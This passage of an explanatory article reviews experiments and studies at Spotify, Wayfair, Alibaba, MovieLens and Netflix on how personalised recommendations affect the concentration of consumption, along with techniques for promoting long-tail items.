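(1/*n*) Σ [1 − cos(Γ*ⱼ*, Γ̄)]²

The cosine is 1 when the two mixes are identical, so intragroup diversity is 0 if everyone listens to the same mix. But it can rise even when each category's share of total listening stays the same. Suppose two people each divide their time equally between comedy and news, and then one switches entirely to comedy and the other to news. Intragroup diversity rises from 0 to 0.09, although each category still has half of all listening.

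The Gini coefficient is better evidence that listening spread across podcasts. It fell from 0.692 to 0.642 for streams. For follows, which resemble subscriptions, it fell from 0.588 to 0.450 among the 200 most-followed podcasts. These figures cover only the leading podcasts in each group, so the biggest shows lost share to others near the top, but it is unclear whether anyone reached podcasts below the cut-off. The change in streams was modest. With popular recommendations, the 100th-ranked podcast had about 9 percent as many streams as the 10th-ranked one, compared with about 10 percent with personalised recommendations.

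### Spillover and fading

The experiment changed only the home page, but it also affected listening that began elsewhere in the app, such as in search or a user's library. Streams from the home page rose by 56 percent and streams from elsewhere by 10 percent. The variety of categories was 18 percent lower for home-page listening and 3 percent lower among people who listened from elsewhere. Intragroup diversity rose by 14 percent on the home page but did not change significantly elsewhere.

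Holtz and colleagues suggest that the recommendations affected what people looked for on their own. Part of the spillover may have a simpler explanation. The row of podcasts disappeared as soon as a user streamed or followed one, so anyone who wanted another episode of a recommended show had to find it elsewhere in the app.

The effects shrank quickly after the experiment and in some cases vanished, which the researchers take as a sign that a company can correct an unwanted change in listening. But Spotify briefly removed the row when the test ended, then gave everyone the personalised version in a less prominent position in late May. Both groups then had the same kind of recommendations, so the difference between them would probably have shrunk anyway. The first few weeks after the experiment are better evidence, and they suggest that two weeks of personalised suggestions did not create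 a lasting habit, though we can infer little from them about the effects of years of recommendations.

### Why podcasts and retail gave opposite results

On Spotify, personalisation narrowed what each user listened to but spread total listening more widely. At the Canadian retailer, recommendations concentrated total sales, while the variety each customer bought stayed about the same or rose slightly. Holtz and colleagues attribute the contrast to differences in algorithms, settings and measures of diversity.

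The Gini coefficient fell on Spotify and rose at the retailer. Both coefficients were calculated across individual items (podcasts and products), so differences in measurement cannot explain the opposite aggregate results. The baseline is a better explanation, because the retailer's control group saw no recommendations and Spotify's saw popular podcasts. In the four-user example, one set of personalised lists produces both patterns, depending on the baseline.

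The baseline also helps explain the individual results. A chart combines many people's tastes, so it can include news, comedy and true crime. A list based on one person's taste is likely to contain more shows of the same kind. Someone who follows the chart may therefore sample more categories, even though they choose from the same hits as everyone else.

The algorithms probably mattered too. Spotify had each user's music history, so it could give different suggestions even to people who had never played a podcast. The retailer could not do this for its many new visitors. Neither experiment included all three conditions (no recommendations, popular items and personalised items), so we can't tell how much of the contrast came from the baseline. Matt and colleagues included all three in their artificial music shop. The hits' share was highest with the bestseller list and lowest with collaborative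 filtering, though chance may explain part of the difference.

### Narrower listening, and who chooses it

A much larger set of Spotify data also links algorithms with narrower consumption. Anderson, Maystre and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify*, examined about 70 billion plays by more than 100 million users in July 2019. They represented each song by 40 numbers, learned from which songs people put together in playlists, so that similar songs had similar numbers. They averaged the numbers for all the songs a person played, then scored the person by how closely their songs matched that average, using cosine similarity. A lower score means more varied listening. Someone who plays one song repeatedly scores 1, and someone who divides their time equally between two unrelated songs scores about 0.71.

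The music Spotify users chose themselves was typically much more varied than the music algorithms chose for them. People whose listening became more varied over time tended to rely less on algorithms. People with varied listening were up to 25 percentage points less likely to leave Spotify than people with narrow listening who played a similar number of songs.

These are associations, and people decide when to let an algorithm choose. A listener might put on an automated jazz station while working and pick songs from many genres at the weekend. Their algorithmic listening would be narrower than their other listening, even if they would have played only jazz at work anyway. The relationship over time has a similar problem, because someone who becomes interested in unfamiliar music may start searching for it and use automated stations less.

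Anderson and colleagues also found in a randomised experiment that choosing relevant songs mattered much more for people with narrow tastes than for people with broad ones. Narrow listeners may use recommendations more because they get more out of them. The category of algorithm-led listening also includes curated playlists. The score ignores popularity, so someone who listens only to obscure ska bands would count as a narrow listener.

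*Follow the guides* (2021) found that algorithmic and editorial recommendations on a music service can have opposite effects on diversity, depending on the type of user. It also compared listening histories with the programming of popular French radio stations. Radio was usually more repetitive than people's own listening, but it often played more songs by less popular artists. Editors may therefore reach further into the tail than charts do, which would make personalisation look less effective when compared with editors than with charts.

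*The Editor vs. the Algorithm*, an experiment by Claussen, Peukert and Sen, also compared personalisation with editors' choices, on a news site. Holtz and colleagues report that personalisation reduced the variety of what individuals read, and that the reduction extended to parts of the site that were not personalised, much as it went beyond the home page on Spotify.

### Wayfair's bestseller rankings

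*Balancing User Privacy and Personalization* (Korganbekova and Zuber, 2024) describes a longer comparison by Wayfair, an American online retailer of furniture and home goods. The experiment ran from January 2020 to December 2021 and included nine million customers. A random group saw products ranked by past popularity, while the others saw rankings based on their own browsing. Everyone saw the popularity ranking on their first visit, because Wayfair knew nothing about them yet, so the results understate the effect of personalisation on returning customers.

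The most detailed analysis covered dining chairs, a category with more than 30,000 products. The 50 most popular chairs would take the top 50 places in a bestseller ranking, but their median position in personalised rankings was 74, on the second page. Less popular products moved up by a median of 241 positions.

Purchases changed much less than rankings did. Customers with personalised rankings bought products whose past revenue was 6 percent lower on average. These products ranked 94 places lower by past sales, but the average rank was around 13,000. Personalisation clearly moved purchases towards less popular products, but only slightly, and lower average popularity doesn't show how evenly sales were spread.

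The change mattered more to small sellers. Those with below-median past revenue earned about $475 each on average with personalised rankings, 20 percent more than the $396 with bestseller rankings. Korganbekova and Zuber also divided sellers into five groups by number of products. The typical increase was between 30 and 87 percent in the groups with fewer products and between 3 and 6 percent in those with more. Small sellers start from little revenue, so a large percentage gain can be a small amount of money.

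The researchers used product photographs to check whether small sellers offered unusual products. Among the 20% of sellers with the smallest ranges, a product closely resembled 34 others on average, compared with 151 among the 20% with the largest ranges. "Niche" here means unusual in appearance, so a niche product can still sell well.

The gains do not appear to have come at customers' expense, since buyers in the personalised group were about 2 percent more likely to buy again within a year. In *Welfare Effects of Personalized Rankings*, Donnelly, Kanodia and Morozov also compared personalised and bestseller rankings in a large retail experiment. They estimated that personalisation substantially increased the benefit to consumers, even though the retailer's algorithm gave some weight to profit.

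Pappalardo and colleagues warn that the choices of users who receive recommendations can affect users in a control group. Over a long experiment, this may have reduced the measured difference. Wayfair bases its bestseller ranking on overall sales, so products that became popular through personalisation could also have moved up the control group's ranking.

### What happens when a shop removes personal data

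In an experiment with 555,800 customers, the Chinese online retailer Alibaba stopped using personal data to choose the home-page products shown to a random group. Recommendations became more concentrated and sales fell sharply, with the heaviest losses among niche merchants, according to *The Value of Personal Data in Internet Commerce*.

According to CKGSB (2024), the Chinese business school where one of the researchers teaches, the number of different products recommended fell from four million to around 280,000, and the top 1,000 products filled 90 percent of the recommendation slots. Customers' click rate on recommendations fell by 75 percent, and the value of sales by 81 percent.

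| | Small and medium-sized sellers | Leading sellers |
|---|---|---|
| Change in page views | −54% | −27% |
| Change in value of sales | −90% | −79% |

If these two groups made up all sellers, the overall decline of 81 percent implies that small and medium-sized sellers' share of sales fell from roughly 19 percent to 10 percent. Leading sellers gained share even though their sales fell by 79 percent. USC Marshall's summary, *The Value of Personal Data in Internet Commerce* (2023), describes the effect on large merchants as insignificant, which is hard to reconcile with that decline.

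Korganbekova and Zuber point out that the test lasted only seven hours, so some customers may have postponed their purchases. Alibaba's losses were far larger than Wayfair's, where customers shown bestseller rankings brought in only about 2 percent less revenue. The difference in setting could explain much of this gap. Someone browsing Wayfair's dining chairs has already shown what they want and can filter the results, while a home page without personal data must draw on millions of unrelated products with little to indicate what the customer wants.

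Privacy rules more often reduce the available data than remove it all. Korganbekova and Zuber therefore retrained Wayfair's algorithm on only the last seven days of each customer's browsing, to imitate Apple's Safari browser, which clears a site's records after a week of inactivity. The algorithm's accuracy fell by almost half and, as in the bookshop example, its recommendations shifted towards popular products because it had too little data on the others. In a simulation of how customers would respond, small and niche sellers lost 8.6 percent of their revenue, while larger sellers were hardly affected.

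### Being noticed and being informed

A recommendation can change what someone chooses by making them notice an item or by leading them to expect to like it. Comparisons between personalised and popularity lists mix these two effects with a third difference, because the items on a personalised list already tend to suit the user better.

In *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, Aridor, Kluver and colleagues (2022) separated the effects in an experiment on MovieLens, a non-commercial site that recommends films but doesn't show them. For each of more than 1,000 users, they took the 750 films that the system rated most suitable and randomly divided them into three groups with similar predicted ratings. The site could recommend films from the first group. It did not recommend films from the second, but surveys asked users how much they expected to like some of them, which brought those films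 to their attention. Films in the third group were neither recommended nor included in the surveys.

Over six months, users watched 1.2 percent of the films in the untreated group, 1.4 percent of those they were asked about, and 3.0 percent of those recommended to them. Being asked about a film therefore raised viewing by 0.2 percentage points and being recommended raised it by 1.8, so noticing a film accounted for about a ninth of the effect of a recommendation. That share may be too low, because a film could be recommended repeatedly and while users were choosing what to watch, whereas a survey question might reach them at another time.

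Other results support the idea that recommendations inform people. Users visited the detail pages of recommended films much more often, but survey questions alone did not have this effect. When people were very uncertain about a film, recommending it made them more confident in their expectations and brought those expectations closer to the site's predicted rating. Recommendations barely changed beliefs about films people already felt sure of.

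This may give personalised lists an advantage over charts in reaching the tail. People have usually heard of the hits and have some idea whether they would like them, so another mention adds little information, while a mention of an obscure film can add more. However, the experiment did not directly compare hits with obscure films, and the recommended films were ones the system already expected each user to enjoy.

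In the same study, watching a film changed people's expectations of similar films, but seeing it recommended did not. Recommending an unfamiliar kind of film may therefore do little to broaden someone's later choices unless they watch it.

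## Do better algorithms reach further into the tail?

Large shops and streaming services already personalise their recommendations, so their usual decision is whether to replace the current algorithm with a better one. If better algorithms have less popularity bias, consumption should spread out as the technology improves. Two studies by researchers at Netflix suggest that it does, though mostly towards moderately popular titles.

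### Two months of improvements

*Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) analyses a 60-day experiment that Netflix ran on 8,559,252 subscribers between February and April 2025. The control group kept the recommender system as it stood at the start, while the treatment group received every improvement engineers released. The engineers changed how they trained the ranking models, how much weight each kind of user action carried, and what information the models used. They also added specialised models for particular parts of the app. None of the changes targeted titles by popularity.

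The researchers ranked titles by how often people in the two groups played them. They defined superstars as the top 5 percent, the long tail as the bottom 50 percent and the middle tail as the 45 percent in between. With the improved system, superstars lost share in both recommendations and plays. Most of that share went to the middle tail, and the long tail's share barely changed.

| Outcome | Change with the improved system |
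|---|---|
| HHI of recommendations | −5.7% |
| HHI of plays | −1.2% |
| Viewing hours | +0.37% |
| Plays | +0.62% |
| Different titles played per user | +1.2% |
| Days with at least one play | +0.21% |

The concentration of plays fell about a fifth as much as the concentration of recommendations. That is unsurprising, because people also search for titles, return to series they have already started and ignore many suggestions. The long tail probably gained a few plays, since its share of plays held roughly steady while total plays rose.

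Ranking titles by their plays during the experiment could hide some successes, because an obscure film that recommendations made popular would count as middle-tail. But when the researchers ranked titles separately within each group, about 95 percent of the titles in one group's bottom half were also in the other's, so few could have left the tail this way.

People found more to watch, but they did not clearly like the typical title more. They watched 1.3 percent more titles for at least 30 minutes on the first day, or to the end if the title was shorter, and gave 0.57 percent more positive ratings. But both measures fell slightly as a proportion of the titles they played. The proportions watched for at least 15 or 45 minutes did not change detectably.

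Extra viewing may explain the lower averages. People in both groups liked the first titles they tried more than later ones, and the improved system led people to try more titles. When the researchers tried to exclude the extra plays, they could not tell whether the remaining plays were better or worse matches than before.

### Did the control group's system go stale?

A frozen system can get worse as new films and series arrive, and the paper does not say whether the control group's models kept retraining on new viewing data. If they did not, part of the measured effect came from their lack of data on recent titles. The gains in viewing held steady or grew from week to week, which could be because the control system was getting worse or because further improvements were steadily released.

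If the control group's models kept retraining, the experiment may have understated the effect, as Wayfair's may have. Most Netflix subscribers had the improved system, so their viewing would have supplied most of the new data. Brennan and Lin (2023), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, call this problem symbiosis bias, and they found it in a large test on a global recommender system. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) gives the example of an algorithm that leads people to recent content. Their activity becomes training data, and the competing algorithm learns from it to recommend recent content too. Netflix's old algorithm could have learned about middle-tail titles in the same way.

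Netflix could separate these effects by adding a third group that uses the old algorithm, retrained only on that group's viewing. But that algorithm would have much less data, which could itself make its recommendations worse.

### Why the middle gained first

Aridor and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which a user's enjoyment of a title is the sum of the title's general appeal, *μ*, and the user's personal liking for it. The system knows *μ* but has only noisy evidence about personal liking. It discounts that evidence when data is scarce, much as the bookshop's system discounted small counts. If personal liking has a variance of 1, a title's score is

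*μ* + *w* × (evidence of personal liking), where *w* = *δλ* ÷ (1 + *δλ*)

Here *λ* is the amount of data about the title and *δ* is the quality of the algorithm. When *δ* is near zero, *w* is also near zero, so the system scores titles by general appeal alone and recommends the hit to everyone.

Suppose a hit, a middle-tail film and a niche film have general appeal of 3, 2 and 1. One user's personal liking for them is 0, 2 and 4, so the niche film suits this user best. Let *λ* be 1 for the middle-tail film and 0.02 for the niche film, and suppose the evidence happens to be accurate.

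| | Hit | Middle-tail film | Niche film | System recommends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score when *δ* = 0.5 | 3.00 | 2.67 | 1.04 | Hit |
| Score when *δ* = 2 | 3.00 | 3.33 | 1.15 | Middle-tail film |
| Score when *δ* = 200 | 3.00 | 3.99 | 4.20 | Niche film |
| True enjoyment | 3 | 4 | 5 | |

The niche film needs a far better algorithm because it has a fiftieth of the data. More data would have the same effect as a better algorithm, since the formula depends only on the product of *δ* and *λ*.

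The size of the shift also depends on how many people have a favourite in each group. Suppose 30 percent of users would most enjoy a middle-tail title and 5 percent a long-tail one. If an improvement lets the system identify both kinds of favourite 10 percentage points more often, the middle tail's share of recommendations rises by 3 percentage points and the long tail's by 0.5. The hits' share falls by 3.5 points, because the system recommends a hit whenever it fails to find the user's favourite.

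The same model shows why average enjoyment can fall even when recommendations improve. Some people switch from a hit to something they like more, which raises the average. Others would have watched nothing and now watch something they like only moderately, which lowers it.

This explanation fits the results, but the experiment does not test it independently. The researchers assume that the middle tail gains more than the long tail at Netflix's current level of technology, so their model predicts what they observed. In their account, the long tail benefits later, once most people who prefer a middle-tail title already get it. This later gain could matter more on a service with millions of obscure items, because together they might be the favourites of many people even if few would choose any one of them first.

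### The older prediction of a shrinking middle

*Search, Design, and Market Structure* (Bar-Isaac, Caruana and Cuñat, 2012), an influential economic theory paper, predicted that easier online search would shrink the middle of the market. In its model, sellers choose between products with broad appeal and niche products that some buyers love and others dislike. When the internet makes searching easier, buyers compare more products. The best sellers offer broad products and win more customers. Some sellers in the middle can no longer compete for everyone, so they switch to niche products with fewer sales and higher profit margins. Some of the customers they give up go to other niche sellers, so both stars and the tail can gain share.

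Bar-Isaac and colleagues pointed to the book trade, where the number of new titles grew by about 10 percent a year between 2002 and 2007 while the market stayed roughly the same size. In the same years, the *Harry Potter* books and *The Da Vinci Code* had unprecedented sales.

The experiment shows that better recommendations can help middle-tail titles over two months. Aridor and colleagues present their results as a challenge to the idea that recommender systems reduce demand for such titles, but that older theory depends on sellers changing their products and prices. Netflix's subscribers pay nothing extra per title, and two months is too short for studios to respond with different films. Better recommendations could therefore help today's middle-tail films even if easier search eventually discouraged studios from making more like them.

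The longer-term evidence that Aridor and colleagues cite points the other way. One study found that digital distribution helped sustain production of medium-budget films. Another, of the German book market, found that online shops carried a larger proportion of middle-tail books than physical shops did.

### Going back to older algorithms

In the second Netflix study, *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026) estimate what would happen if the company replaced its recommender system with a much simpler one. They used 35 days of viewing by about two million subscribers in the United States, where the catalogue has roughly 7,000 titles. They built a statistical model in which the appeal of a title on a given day depends on the subscriber's tastes, inferred from what they have watched, plus a bonus if Netflix recommends it. The bonus varies with the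 title and its place on the home page.

Netflix recommends titles to people who are likely to enjoy them anyway, so a simple comparison would exaggerate the effect of recommendations. The researchers relied on exploration, the practice of showing items of uncertain appeal to learn about them. Exploration makes some recommendations partly random, so two people with the same tastes can see different titles.

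They checked the model against a five-week experiment with eight groups of about one million users. Each group saw more titles of one kind, such as films or series in a certain language, and fewer of the others. The model's predictions of which titles would gain or lose viewers correlated at 0.86 with the actual results. The changes were no larger than those in Netflix's routine tests, so the experiment is weaker evidence for the model's predictions about replacing the whole system.

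| Replacement for the current system | Engagement | HHI of viewing | Gini coefficient of viewing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random titles | −16% | −2.5% | −0.7% |
| Same popular titles for everyone | −12% | +42.5% | −0.1% |
| Matrix factorisation | −4% | +37.5% | +1.1% |

The study measures engagement as the chance that a person watches something on a given day. A popularity list would concentrate viewing much more than the current personalised system does, which is consistent with the podcast experiment at Spotify. The current system appears to concentrate viewing only slightly more than random recommendations would. The study has no version without recommendations, and random ones are an imperfect substitute because they give obscure titles more exposure than an empty page would.

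The matrix factorisation result deserves caution because Zielnicki and colleagues used a basic, untuned version, which they say does not represent any system Netflix actually used. A tuned version might have lost less engagement. It might also have produced quite different concentration, since changing one setting reversed the result in the simulation by Zeng and colleagues. On the other hand, Zielnicki and colleagues assume that people would trust the worse recommendations as much as the current ones, which could make their estimate of lost engagement too low.

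The two studies also imply a surprisingly fast pace of progress. Matrix factorisation was Netflix's general approach about ten years earlier, and going back to it would reduce engagement by 4 percent. Two months of improvements in the experiment raised the number of days with a play by 0.21 percent, which is about a twentieth of the 4 percent in a sixtieth of the time. Progress may have accelerated, or the 4 percent may be too low. Part of the gain may have come from the control system becoming outdated.

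### Why the HHI rose and the Gini coefficient hardly moved

In a catalogue of 7,000 titles, a shift in consumption among a few hits can greatly change the HHI, which depends mostly on the biggest titles, but barely change the Gini coefficient.

Suppose ten hits each have 2 percent of viewing, 690 middle titles split 60 percent equally, and the remaining 6,300 titles split 20 percent equally. A new system then shifts viewing from the middle titles to the hits, raising each hit's share to 2.5 percent.

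| | Before | Hits gain 5 points from the middle | The bottom 6,300 also gain 0.5 points from the middle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the ten hits | 20% | 25% | 25% |
| Share of the 690 middle titles | 60% | 55% | 54.5% |
| Share of the other 6,300 | 20% | 20% | 20.5% |
| HHI | 0.0045 | 0.0067 | 0.0067 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.719 | 0.724 | 0.719 |

The HHI rises by 48 percent in both cases. The Gini coefficient rises by 0.7 percent in the first case, and in the second it returns to its starting value because a small gain spread over thousands of obscure titles offsets a large gain for ten hits. A similar offset may have occurred with Netflix's simulated popularity list, though the paper does not report which groups of titles gained or lost. Zielnicki and colleagues suggest instead that the list would concentrate viewing on a small set of about equally dominant titles, while matrix factorisation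 would also increase inequality within that set.

The inverse of the HHI is the number of equal-sized titles that would produce the same concentration of viewing. That number would be about 30 percent lower with the popularity list and 27 percent lower with matrix factorisation. This drop matters more to a studio with a moderately successful film than the nearly constant Gini coefficient does. Neither measure shows what happens to the most obscure titles.

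### Who watches because of a recommendation?

Zielnicki and colleagues compared the chance that someone watches a title Netflix recommends to them with the chance that an average user watches the same title without a recommendation. They divided the difference into three parts:

- Selection, 51.3 percent: Netflix recommends the title to people who were already more likely to watch it.
- Exposure, 6.8 percent: a recommendation makes even an average user more likely to watch.
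- Targeting, 41.9 percent: a recommendation has a larger effect on the people Netflix chooses than on an average user.

According to the model, a recommendation roughly triples an average user's chance of watching a title. If that chance rises from 0.1 percent to 0.3 percent, the percentages above imply that it rises from about 1.6 percent to about 3 percent for the people Netflix chooses. A recommendation therefore adds about seven times as much viewing when Netflix picks the recipient as when it picks someone at random.

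In the simulation with matrix factorisation, the three parts were about equal. Targeting was most valuable for moderately popular titles. It matters less for hits because they appeal to so many people, while the audience for the most obscure titles may be too small to find. This agrees with the experiment, but the two studies share a company and several researchers and use data from overlapping months.

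The targeting figure also depends on the statistical model, which gives a title the same recommendation bonus for every user. A bonus that raises a 0.1 percent chance to 0.3 percent raises a 1 percent chance to almost 3 percent, so the gain is about ten times as large for the user who was already more interested. The model assumes this relationship, and the experiment with eight groups did not test it directly.

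### How small a tail is Netflix's?

In a catalogue of 7,000 titles, the top 5 percent is 350 titles, the middle tail is about 3,150 and the long tail is 3,500. Quickflix, the DVD rental service in Elberse's study, had more than twice as many titles. Netflix also chose every title it carries, whereas most obscure tracks on a music service are there because somebody uploaded them. The same 5 percent cut-off would class more than 12 million of the 253 million tracks counted in 2025 as superstars. The middle-tail finding is therefore about films and series that a music service would probably treat as part of its head.

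Everyone who wrote the two papers worked for Netflix, as an employee or a paid contractor, and the company has an interest in evidence that its recommendations work. The papers also report only percentage changes in the HHI and the Gini coefficient, so outsiders cannot tell how concentrated viewing on Netflix is. Still, the experiment randomly assigned millions of subscribers, so it is strong evidence about the direction in which concentration changed on Netflix.

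### Can models that read the content help?

If scarce data holds back the tail, a system could use information about the items themselves. Zielnicki and colleagues compared two versions of their statistical model. One learned about each title from what people watched, and the other used descriptions based on cast, genre and tags that Netflix staff or other people had assigned. With data from all two million users, the viewing-based version predicted the results of the eight-group experiment better, explaining 73 percent of the variation compared with 65 percent. With data from fewer than about 30 percent of the users, the description-based version did better.

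Many new recommender systems combine the two kinds of information through semantic IDs, which are short sequences of codes that describe an item's content. A system turns a video's images, sound and text into a list of numbers, then compresses the list into a few codes. The first code might stand for gaming and the second for building games as opposed to shooting games. A new video shares codes with older videos, so the system can apply what it has learned about the older videos to the new one.

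*PLUM* (He, Heldt and colleagues, 2025) describes a system YouTube uses that combines semantic IDs with Google's Gemini language model. For long videos, 95 percent of the system's recommendations were spread over 2.6 times as many different videos as an older model's. For Shorts, YouTube's short videos, they were spread over 13.2 times as many. In a live test, adding the new system's suggestions raised views by 0.80 percent for long videos and 0.39 percent for Shorts, compared with taking more suggestions from the older model.

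A wider range of recommendations need not reach far into YouTube's tail. The older model's vocabulary held on the order of ten million videos. Even if it had recommended all of them, 13 times as many would be about 130 million, less than half a percent of the 29 billion videos that Omdia estimated YouTube had. He and colleagues also measured which videos the system showed, but did not report how views were spread between popular and obscure ones.

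Other live tests found gains for new items. In *Beyond Item IDs*, Sun, Lin and colleagues (2026) replaced the individual video IDs in users' viewing histories with semantic IDs on a short-video platform with billions of users. Views that the platform counted as satisfying rose by 0.86 percent overall and by 6.81 percent for recently uploaded videos. But the gains for new videos may not have gone to obscure ones, because a new video from a famous channel can be an immediate hit.

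Spotify added a similar system to its podcast recommendations for 21 days. *Deploying Semantic ID-based Generative Retrieval for Large-Scale Podcast Discovery at Spotify* (2026) reports that streams outside users' listening habits rose by 5.4 percent and streams of shows new to them rose by 14.3 percent. Some of those shows may already have been popular on Spotify. On Tmall, a Chinese shopping site, a system designed to transfer knowledge from popular products to obscure ones raised the value of sales by 3.47 percent, according to *From Head to Tail* (2026). That figure covers all products, so the gain could have come mostly from popular ones.

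Offline tests are less encouraging about the tail itself. In *Generative Recommenders Forget the Long Tail*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied systems that produce an item's semantic ID one code at a time. They defined the tail as the least frequent 80 percent of items, and tested whether the systems could find each user's latest choice when it was hidden. When that choice was a tail item, it was among the system's 50 candidates only 5 to 12 percent of the time.

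Part of the cause is how such a system searches. At each step it keeps only the most probable partial sequences, and the probability of a partial sequence is the sum of the probabilities of all the items that begin with it. Suppose ten items with the same first code each have a 3 percent chance of being the user's next choice, and another item, alone under its own code, has an 8 percent chance. A system that could keep only one first code would keep the group, with its combined 30 percent chance, and discard the single most likely item. Popular items tend to make their whole group more probable, so the search discards obscure items in less popular groups early.

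A longer list of candidates did not solve the problem. When the researchers added 25 tail items that had often appeared alongside the user's earlier choices, the list gained 98 to 159 correct answers in each of four tests. But the system placed at most nine of them in its top ten, because it still scored popular items higher.

The remedy that worked was a form of collaborative filtering, a method that often favours hits. Huang and colleagues raised the scores of tail items that had often appeared alongside the user's earlier choices. They gave popular items no such bonus, because those appear alongside almost everything. The proportion of hidden tail items in the top ten rose by 2.5 to 13.3 percentage points, with no loss of overall accuracy.

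These results are compatible with the gains for new videos, which start with no viewing history. Huang and colleagues used shopping data that left out items with fewer than five interactions, so even the tail items had some history to learn from. *Bridging the Semantic-Collaborative Gap* (2026) similarly found that a system trained on both content and viewing behaviour promoted new titles more effectively than one that used content alone. Huang and colleagues' offline tests cannot show whether people would choose more tail items if a service recommended them this way.

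## Can the loop be reversed, and at what cost?

Companies that want to spread consumption across more items can already change how a recommender system learns from its data, reorder the lists it produces, or reserve some recommendations for items it has little data on.

A remedy that favors tail items can have three effects: the system recommends more of them, people consume more of them, and the system keeps recommending them after the special treatment ends and it retrains. Suppose a music service adds an obscure song to 1,000 lists and ten people play it, while a typical hit gets 100 plays from 1,000 lists. The lists now include more of the tail, but listening has hardly changed. When the system retrains on these plays, it ranks the song below the hits and drops it. If 120 people had played the song, the system would have kept recommending it.

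Most researchers have checked only whether the recommendation lists change. Da Silva and Jannach (2025) surveyed one family of remedies in *Calibrated Recommendations* and found that 88 percent of the studies used offline evaluation. Only one paper reported a test on a live service.

### Giving more weight to rare exposures

One remedy corrects the training data for how often the system showed each item. It weights each play, click or purchase by the inverse of the share of users who were shown the item. A click on an item shown to 1 percent of users gets a weight of 100, while a click on an item shown to half of them gets a weight of 2.

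Suppose a service has 10,000 users. It showed an obscure song to 100 of them, and three played it. It showed a hit to 5,000, and 500 played it. The raw data make the hit look 167 times as popular. After weighting, the estimates are 300 plays for the obscure song and 1,000 for the hit, which is what each would get if everyone saw it and responded at the same rate.

The weights also magnify noise. One more listener would raise the obscure song's estimate from 300 to 400, but the hit's only from 1,000 to 1,002. If 3 percent of users really would play the obscure song, a sample of 100 people would usually produce between one and five plays, and so an estimate between 100 and 500. Engineers can make the estimates steadier by capping the weights, say at 20, but the obscure song's three plays would then count as only 60, which brings back some of the original bias.

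The calculation also assumes that the 100 people were typical. If the system picked the people most likely to enjoy the song, 300 is too high. A better version weights each response based on the chance that the system would show the song to that user, with small weights for fans and large ones for unlikely listeners. Researchers often have no record of these chances and estimate them from popularity, so they can mistake a song that few people like for one that few people saw. If the system never shows the song to some kinds of listener, weighting can't correct for their missing responses.

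### Making room on the list

Re-ranking leaves the algorithm alone and reorders its output. Abdollahpouri, Burke and Mobasher (2018), in *Popularity-Aware Item Weighting for Long-Tail Recommendation*, gave each item the score

(1 − *α*) × (predicted rating) + *α* ÷ log(number of ratings)

The second part is a bonus that shrinks as an item becomes more popular, and *α* sets how much it counts. When *α* is one half, the order is the same as if the system simply added the bonus to the predicted rating. Here is how that would change a five-film list, using natural logarithms:

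| Film | Number of ratings | Predicted rating | Bonus | Total | Old place | New place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2,000 | 4.60 | 0.13 | 4.73 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1,500 | 4.50 | 0.14 | 4.64 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 1,800 | 4.45 | 0.13 | 4.58 | 3 | 4 |
| D | 2,500 | 4.40 | 0.13 | 4.53 | 4 | 6 |
| E | 1,200 | 4.36 | 0.14 | 4.50 | 5 | 7 |
| F | 50 | 4.33 | 0.26 | 4.59 | 6 | 3 |
| G | 40 | 4.30 | 0.27 | 4.57 | 7 | 5 |

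The obscure films F and G replace D and E. The average predicted rating of the five films on the list falls only from 4.46 to 4.44, because the predicted ratings of F and G were almost as high as those of D and E. A tail film with a predicted rating of 4.0 would have stayed off the list.

Accuracy fell more in the researchers' offline test on MovieLens. They defined the tail as films outside the most popular 20 percent and left out films with fewer than 30 ratings. With *α* at one half, about two of every ten recommendations came from the tail. The share of recommendations that matched films in users' held-back data fell from about 30 to 25 percent.

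Two algorithms reached that level in very different ways. With BPR, the share of tail films that appeared on at least one user's list rose from 24 to 50 percent. With the other, a form of matrix factorisation, that share stayed at about 1.4 percent, so the system was probably showing the same few obscure films to more people.

The average share of tail items per list does not measure how many different tail items are recommended. *Reducing Popularity Bias in Recommendation Over Time* (Abdollahpouri and Burke, 2019) illustrates this with lists of two popular and three tail items. The average is the same whether every user gets the same three tail items, so that only those three gain exposure, or the three differ from user to user, in which case hundreds might.

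One solution is to keep a record of past recommendations and use it to adjust later ones. In a 50-round simulation with MovieLens users, this raised the share of tail films (those with 506 ratings or fewer) recommended in each round from 0.06 to 1.5 percent, with almost no loss of accuracy. But the average recommended film had 1,820 ratings, compared with 1,844 before. The system recommended many more tail films, but each to very few people, and most recommendations still went to hits.

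### Matching each user's taste for hits

A bonus for every tail item treats a blockbuster fan and a lover of obscure films alike. Popularity calibration instead tries to keep each user's popularity deviation low, so that each list has the same mix of popular and obscure items as the user's history. If 60 percent of a person's past films came from the head, 20 percent from the middle tail and 20 percent from the long tail, a five-film list should contain three, one and one.

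The system usually starts from a longer list, such as the 100 items with the highest predicted relevance. It fills the final list one place at a time, and each time picks the item that gives the best value of

(1 − *λ*) × relevance − *λ* × (mismatch between the list and the user's history)

The system ignores the mismatch when *λ* is 0 and relevance when *λ* is 1. Abdollahpouri and colleagues found in offline tests that matching users' tastes in this way also reduced popularity bias across the catalogue. This makes sense because the algorithms they studied recommended hits far more often than users had chosen them.

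Schirmer, Martynec and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Recommendations with User Popularity Preferences*, found the opposite mismatch in a transformer, a newer kind of system. They trained it on two sets of MovieLens ratings, a set of beer reviews and a record of places people visited in Tokyo. The recommended places were about as popular as the ones users chose themselves. In the other three datasets, recommendations were mostly less popular than users' own choices, but the gap was small. About 45 percent of the items in users' histories were less popular than the median recommended item, compared with the 50 percent expected if the two had matched.

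The researchers then adjusted the system without retraining it. They fed it artificial histories, some made up only of popular items and others only of obscure ones, and averaged the numbers each kind produced inside the network. The difference between the two averages was a direction representing popularity. For each user, they estimated whether the recommendations were too popular or too obscure, and shifted the user's numbers along that direction by a matching amount.

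| Dataset | Mismatch after personal adjustment | Mismatch after pushing everyone towards the tail |
|---|---|---|
| Places in Tokyo | −4% | +143% |
| MovieLens, 1 million ratings | −16% | +106% |
| MovieLens, 20 million ratings | −9% | −10% |

These results are for the strongest adjustment that lowered the system's accuracy score by no more than a tenth. On the beer reviews, the personal adjustment also reduced the mismatch by 9 percent, while the uniform adjustment increased it.

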